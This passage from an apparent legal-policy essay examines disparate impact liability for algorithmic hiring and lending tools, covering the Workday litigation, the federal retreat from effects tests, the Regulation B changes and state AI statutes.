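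Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants, since the maker takes no part in the decision. She had also asked the company about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination without that knowledge. Lin reasoned that if vendors were exempt as well, nobody would be liable.

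Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. Mobley had no statistics on other applicants, but she thought that his hundred rejections across many industries and his allegations of biased training data made a disparity plausible. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, which is not enough under the federal appeals court's precedents. The same rule would have protected the knowing lender. Lin accepted that the software could have inferred Mobley's race and age from his college, Morehouse, and his graduation year, but he had not adequately alleged that anyone meant to use those proxies.

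The judge allowed the plaintiff to ask to restore his intent claims if discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of the suit, revealed a discriminatory purpose. He could get discovery only because his impact claims had survived. A plaintiff who must plead intent at the start has to find evidence of it before gaining access to the company's emails and models.

Other plaintiffs have since joined the case. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). She also kept a disability claim based on proxies for illness, such as signs of medical leave, because she had already given the plaintiff permission to amend it. Since that reason was procedural, her ruling did little to settle whether the proxy theory is sound.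 She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim because nobody had sought permission to add it. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false and maintains that its technology considers only job qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

### The federal retreat from effects tests

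On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. According to the order, such liability presumes discrimination wherever groups have different results, pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, and conflicts with the Constitution. The order changed what the government enforces, but it could not repeal Title VII or overrule *Griggs* and *Inclusive Communities*, so workers and tenants can still sue.

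In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the effects test from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs cannot bring effects claims in the department's place, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals may not sue to enforce those regulations. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact rule. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

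The government still opposes the deliberate use of proxies. Justice Department guidance of July 2025 warned recipients of federal funds against neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" requirements, chosen as substitutes for race or sex. The amended credit regulation follows the same logic. Its new commentary, quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, makes a neutral criterion unlawful if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by a protected trait. Because the rule covers "advantaging", a bank that replaced the name-change variable in order to approve more divorced applicants might have to defend its decision, as New Haven did, while a bank that kept the variable for profit would not.

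Elsewhere in the same regulation, the test for statements that discourage people from applying is what the lender "knows or should know" a reasonable person would believe. That standard covers careless lenders as well as hostile ones, so the agency evidently considers a negligence rule workable for advertising.

If each law in the table covered marital status and, for the first row, a state owned the bank, the three lenders would fare as follows.

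| Law | Hostile lender | Knowing lender | Unaware lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection clause | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Fair Housing Act | Unlawful | Must justify the variable | Must justify the variable |
| Federal credit regulation before July 21, 2026 | Unlawful | Must justify the variable | Must justify the variable |
| Federal credit regulation since then | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
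| EU discrimination law | Unlawful | Must justify the variable, if it isn't direct discrimination | Must justify the variable, if it isn't direct discrimination |

The main argument for the change rests on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of listed traits but, unlike Title VII, has no phrase about adversely affecting people. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Wants to Eliminate Disparate Impact Claims Under ECOA* (2025) reports that the CFPB, when it proposed the rule, pointed out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. According to Manatt's *CFPB Proposes Major Changes to Regulation B*, the agency also feared that the effects test discourages innovation and leads lenders to base decisions on group results instead of creditworthiness.

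Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test for credit, that regulators of both parties applied it for almost fifty years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. *Inclusive Communities* also gives them some textual support. The Court read one of the two housing provisions in that case to include disparate impact, although the provision, which covers mortgage lending, only forbids people to "discriminate" because of race and doesn't mention effects. But the justices read it alongside a neighbouring provision with broader wording, and the credit statute has no such wording.

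Interviews about lenders' testing practices suggest that the agency's fear about the predicted effect on group results is overstated. Firms that reject a fairer model because it performs a hundredth of a point worse are not acting as if the law forced quotas on them. But the interviews can't show what lenders would have done under stricter enforcement.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Urban League sued in October. The National Fair Housing Alliance has also sued, in Washington, D.C., over the 32-day comment period, the agency's cost-benefit analysis and the acting director's authority. Judges will interpret the Act for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A borrower who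 is refused a car loan can therefore still argue that the CFPB is wrong, but can no longer cite its regulation. Mortgage borrowers can still use the Fair Housing Act, although it doesn't list marital status.

### State laws on algorithms

States can keep effects tests that federal agencies drop, and several have adopted such tests for software. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait, and treat whether an employer tested for bias as relevant to its defence. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that extend to automated decision tools. Maryland added a discriminatory-effects standard to its housing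 law in May 2026.

Massachusetts has applied a standard that does not require the state to allege discriminatory intent. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company whose underwriting model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test for this effect.

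Unlike the Illinois law, Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, requires intent. It prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Supporters of this approach can argue that a company knows its own purposes and can comply without guessing which disparities a regulator will find. Supporters of the Illinois approach can answer that a vendor's software reaches applicants through many employers, possibly none of which intends to discriminate. An employer that uses the same unexamined model to hire in both states could be liable under the Illinois law but not the Texas one, though workers in either state who can afford to sue can still use Title VII's effects test.
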